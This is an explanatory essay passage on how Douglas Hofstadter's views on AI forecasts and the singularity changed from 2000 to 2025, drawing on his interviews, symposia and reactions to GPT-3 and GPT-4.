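where *L* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the time at which growth has reached half the ceiling. The curve falls short of a pure exponential by the same fraction that it has reached of its ceiling. At 1 per cent of the ceiling it is only 1 per cent too low, which nobody could see on a chart of historical computers, yet fewer than seven doublings remain. Past growth therefore cannot show that the ceiling is far away. Kurzweil's answer was that a new technology starts a new curve when the old one flattens. Even without a new technology, an S-curve would stop machines from reaching the brain's computing power only if its ceiling were lower than that.

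steve.blog's *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), a note by someone at the summit, reports that Hofstadter used his own cartoons to refute Kurzweil's prediction of uploading. The "ribit" and "robot" in the Psybertron title suggest that they included the fish and scientist cartoons from 2000. Those cartoons make fun of people who cannot imagine a silicon mind, so they would be an odd way to prove that uploading is impossible. More likely he was attacking Kurzweil's confidence about how and when it would happen.

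Hofstadter also complained about Kurzweil's critics. According to the Psybertron account, he was concerned that mainstream scientists neither took the central ideas seriously nor found serious arguments against them. The Science and Reason blogger, who attended, thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The complaint was reasonable, but in 2000 he had kept off his panel the critics with the most fundamental objection, those who thought intelligence required a biological brain.

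### Why he disliked Kurzweil's future

In 2007 Hofstadter published *I Am a Strange Loop*, a book about the self, and talked about the forecasters in two interviews. He told the magazine *American Scientist* that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books mixed solid ideas with crazy ones, as if someone had put good food and dog excrement through a blender. He said it was very hard to separate the good ideas from the rubbish because both men were intelligent, and that this was why he had got involved in a subject he found unsavoury.

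Someone Hofstadter calls Kelly, presumably Kevin Kelly from the Stanford panel, had asked him why the new book did not discuss the singularity. Hofstadter answered that the subject rather disgusted him and that he was writing for people alive now, who still had bodies. He conceded that in thirty years everyone might be software in a virtual world and his questions might no longer make sense, but AI of that kind did not seem to him to be on the horizon.

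Hofstadter was disappointed with the speakers at his symposia. In passages reproduced in Documenting the Coming Singularity, he said that they "didn't confront their own ideas", and that he heard people urging each other to go faster but nobody asking whether the result would be good. This criticism is unfair to Joy, whose whole talk in 2000 was about whether people should go ahead, but fairer to Kurzweil, who conceded only near the end of the afternoon that some caution was wise.

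An anonymous reader of the post found the question annoying. The reader wrote that nobody could have said 150 years ago whether cars would be good, and that they turned out to be both good and bad. But people could see what cars did and then change the roads, engines and laws. They might not get that chance with machines that had replaced them, which is a reason to ask early even if the answer is uncertain.

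In September 2007 Hofstadter said that the slow progress of AI had not disappointed him at all (Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, 2008, *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"*). If researchers had come close to human intelligence in a few decades, he would have feared that human minds were not deep, and he would have lost respect for humanity. He preferred a world "where computers are still very very stupid", and he enjoyed laughing at the inflexible programs that he and his students wrote. He considered himself the real optimist because he thought Kurzweil's hopes for technology rested on a deeply pessimistic view of the mind.

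But someone can believe that the mind is enormously complex and still accept Kurzweil's forecast, if they expect exponential growth in computing to catch up with it. Kurzweil himself put the brain's computing power far higher than Moravec did.

Hofstadter's objection to uploading was more practical. As he described Kurzweil's scenario, trillions of tiny robots would travel through the brain's blood vessels and send back data on its wiring. A general-purpose program could then run the data without anyone needing to understand how the mind worked. Hofstadter had imagined something similar in "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", in which the data fill a huge book and a person does the calculations by hand.

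Hofstadter did not claim that such a copy would have no mind. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that there is no sharp line between simulating a mind and having one, and that fragments of a dead person's soul survive in the brains of those who knew the person well. He objected that a mind alone in a computer would go mad, since it needs a complex world and other minds. He acknowledged that Kurzweil had an answer to this too, which was virtual worlds full of uploaded people.

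Hofstadter conceded that the predictions were possible in principle, but he disliked them and doubted their timing. He said that the predicted world would be the end of human life, and that wanting to live forever in it was selfish. He did not know how long it would take to arrive, but guessed "Centuries, at least".

Hofstadter also thought Kurzweil was terrified of death and that this clouded his scientific judgement. Even if so, a forecast can be correct whatever its author hopes for. The same suspicion applies to Hofstadter, who strongly wanted AI to be far away and had just explained how upset he would have been by faster progress. In the interview he gave no calculation to support his guess that AI was centuries away.

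### His fear at Google in 2014

In May 2014 Hofstadter spoke to about twenty Google engineers, several of whom had been drawn into AI by his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. His former doctoral student Melanie Mitchell recalls in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that he told them he was terrified. Her longer quotations come from an interview with him afterwards, but she says they match what he told the engineers.

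Hofstadter began with chess, calling his old prediction that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone "dead wrong". Eliot Hearst had convinced him that the best players succeed by recognising kinds of positions, and that programs could not do this. In his 2001 essay on EMI, Hofstadter had taken Deep Blue's victory to show only that chess was more mechanical than people had realised. In 2014 he described the improvement of chess programs as his first reason for doubt. He said EMI's music had terrified him.

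Hofstadter was also troubled that Google had embraced Kurzweil, whom it had hired in 2012. He remained very sceptical of the singularity, but he thought the forecasters might be wrong only about the date. In that case, people would believe that nothing was happening until computers were suddenly smarter than they were. He did not want his children to be "left in the dust".

Hofstadter's fear seemed to mystify the engineers, several of whom expected human-level AI within thirty years and did not find the idea frightening. Mitchell, who doubted that it would arrive within a hundred, was also confused, and understood him only after they talked later. According to Mitchell, he mainly feared that intelligence, creativity and perhaps even consciousness would be too easy to produce, and that a "bag of tricks" would be enough. He was less afraid that AI would become too clever, too invasive or malicious.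 He told her that if a small chip could do what Chopin's mind did, it would destroy his sense of what humanity was about.

Mitchell's explanation accounts for the engineers' puzzlement, since they were hoping to find the same simple methods that Hofstadter dreaded. No safety precaution could relieve this fear, because even a perfectly obedient machine that composed like Chopin would confirm it. He also feared what would happen to people, as his remark about his children showed. That fear would be just as serious if human minds turned out to be very deep and machines became deeper still.

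### His change of mind in 2023

Hofstadter showed little of this alarm in his published articles. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he described nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. He concluded that GPT-3 had no concepts behind its answers, only an enormous amount of absorbed text. But GPT-3 tended to respond as if the premise of its prompt were true, which made the test harsher than it looked. Other users found that it could identify nonsense if the instructions mentioned that a question might be nonsense, and its successor GPT-4 handled several of his questions correctly.

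A year later Hofstadter told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that some of his most basic beliefs were collapsing. He had learned to program around 1960, when the slightest typing error could ruin a program. To him, AI meant making rigid machines behave fluidly, which he had expected to take hundreds of years. Even then he imagined machines slowly approaching the human level. He had never thought they would surpass or even rival it in practice, although he saw no reason in principle why they could not.

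In the interview, Hofstadter said that systems that gave him pause had begun to appear perhaps twenty years earlier, and that more had then arrived at an accelerating pace. He listed Deep Blue, the programs that beat leading Go players, machine translation, and finally systems that could answer difficult questions in ordinary language and write poetry. The last of these, ChatGPT and GPT-4, seemed to him to have something behind the words that might deserve to be called an "I", a feeling he did not have about the automated voice at his pharmacy.

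His reasoning began with a program he wrote in the mid-1960s, which produced grammatical sentences from randomly chosen words. The results were sometimes funny and sometimes almost sensible, but he decided that they meant nothing because the words did not correspond to anything in the world. He came to think that symbols acquire meaning when they correspond to real things consistently over a long time. By 2023 he thought that the new systems' words did this to a great extent, despite mistakes such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd (if *n* is 1, the number is 4). He argued that if the words have meaning, there are ideas behind them, and that ideas imply thinking, which implies some degree of consciousness.

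He called this a slippery slope, and a critic could stop at any point on it. Searle would reject the first step, while others might accept that a machine thinks but deny that it feels anything. The columnist David Brooks, who phoned Hofstadter that July, objected that chatbots reproduce the results of human thought from their training text but have none of the experience behind it.

Hofstadter had long argued in his research that people think mostly by analogy, finding the essence of a complicated situation and matching it to a familiar one. He told Brooks that AI had been unable to do this reliably two years earlier and was now doing it all the time. This is evidence that he was judging ChatGPT by an old standard rather than an easier one invented for it. It supports his claim about thinking more than his claim about consciousness, which also depends on his view that thinking and consciousness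 always go together.

Hofstadter was puzzled that signals in these systems pass through the network in only one direction, because he would never have expected deep thought to come from such an arrangement. His theory of the self made this especially surprising, since it explains an "I" as a loop in which a system represents itself. Each pass through a language model does go one way, but the model writes its answer one small piece at a time and takes in everything it has written before producing the next piece, so the whole process contains a loop. This may or may not be the kind of loop his theory requires.

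The fear he had described at Google now seemed to him to be coming true. He told Kim that perhaps the human mind was less complex and mysterious than he had believed when he wrote his books. He felt inferior to machines that knew vastly more and worked vastly faster, and it almost seemed to him that people deserved to be eclipsed because they so often forget things, get confused and contradict themselves.

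Hofstadter may have been too hard on people. In his 2001 essay he wrote that he did not expect full human intelligence to come from anything with a far simpler architecture than the brain. The basic design of a language model is fairly simple, but training adds an enormous amount of detail. GPT-3 contained 175 billion learned numbers, about 1/570 of Moravec's figure of 100 trillion synapses in a brain, but still far too many to call the model a small chip full of tricks. Much of what it learned also came from human writing, so its success may partly reflect the depth of the people who wrote it.

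His other fear had also grown. He told Kim it was unclear but conceivable that machines would destroy humanity, and that if they did not, they might still become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He said he thought about this practically every day and that it depressed him more than anything had for a very long time. When an audience member asked what else in history had terrified so many clever people, he immediately answered "Fire", and added that people might already have set the forest on fire.

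Hofstadter still disliked some of what the systems wrote. In *The Atlantic* that July, he criticised an essay GPT-4 had generated in his voice about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found it generic and quite unlike the true story, and argued that a chatbot's voice should not replace that of a living, reflecting person. The article reads very differently from the podcast, but the two are compatible, because a system can imitate one author poorly and still be improving fast enough to frighten him.

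### His view in 2025

In an email interview in June 2025, Hofstadter told the science writer John Horgan that he was still very frightened (*Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, 2025). He now worried about all of current AI and its apparently unstoppable momentum, rather than ChatGPT in particular. He now called a singularity "very possible" and thought humanity might design its own successors and end up like cockroaches or amoebas compared with them.

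He also explained the origin of the question that opened the Stanford symposium. In about 1993 he wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether Moravec's "mind children" would count as "us" as great-great-grandchildren would. A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093. In 2025 he was wondering whether to change it again, to 2033. The table lists these titles with his other estimates.

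| When | What he wrote or said | Approximate distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Essay title with the year 2493 | 500 years |
| A few years later | Title changed to 2093 | Under 100 years |
| September 2007 | "Centuries, at least" | 200 years or more |
| June 2023 | Five years, twenty years or no idea | 5 to 20 years |
| June 2025 | Considering 2033 for the title | 8 years |

The titles are questions, not forecasts, and he recalled the first two from memory. Still, they suggest that his estimate did not shrink steadily over time. He seems to have been more worried in the late 1990s, after he had heard EMI's mazurkas and while Kurzweil and Moravec were publishing their books, than in 2007. He is not known to have said whether the sceptics on his panel reassured him. His two guesses from 2023 point to 2028 and 2043, on either side of Kurzweil's 2029, but he presented them as conflicting feelings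 and had no method for choosing between them.

Hofstadter's change of mind is in one respect more persuasive than his earlier scepticism, because he hated the conclusion he reached in 2023 but had wanted to believe his 2007 view. Wishful thinking is therefore unlikely to explain the change, though his dates could still be wrong, since frightened people can also misjudge the speed of progress.

Hofstadter disliked the predicted outcome throughout, but he never quite objected to machine minds as such. He told Kim that giving way to successors might be acceptable if it took hundreds of years. The original title of his essay had referred to five hundred years, long enough for people to come to see the newcomers as their descendants. In 2025 he compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and, enjoying the ride, speeds up.
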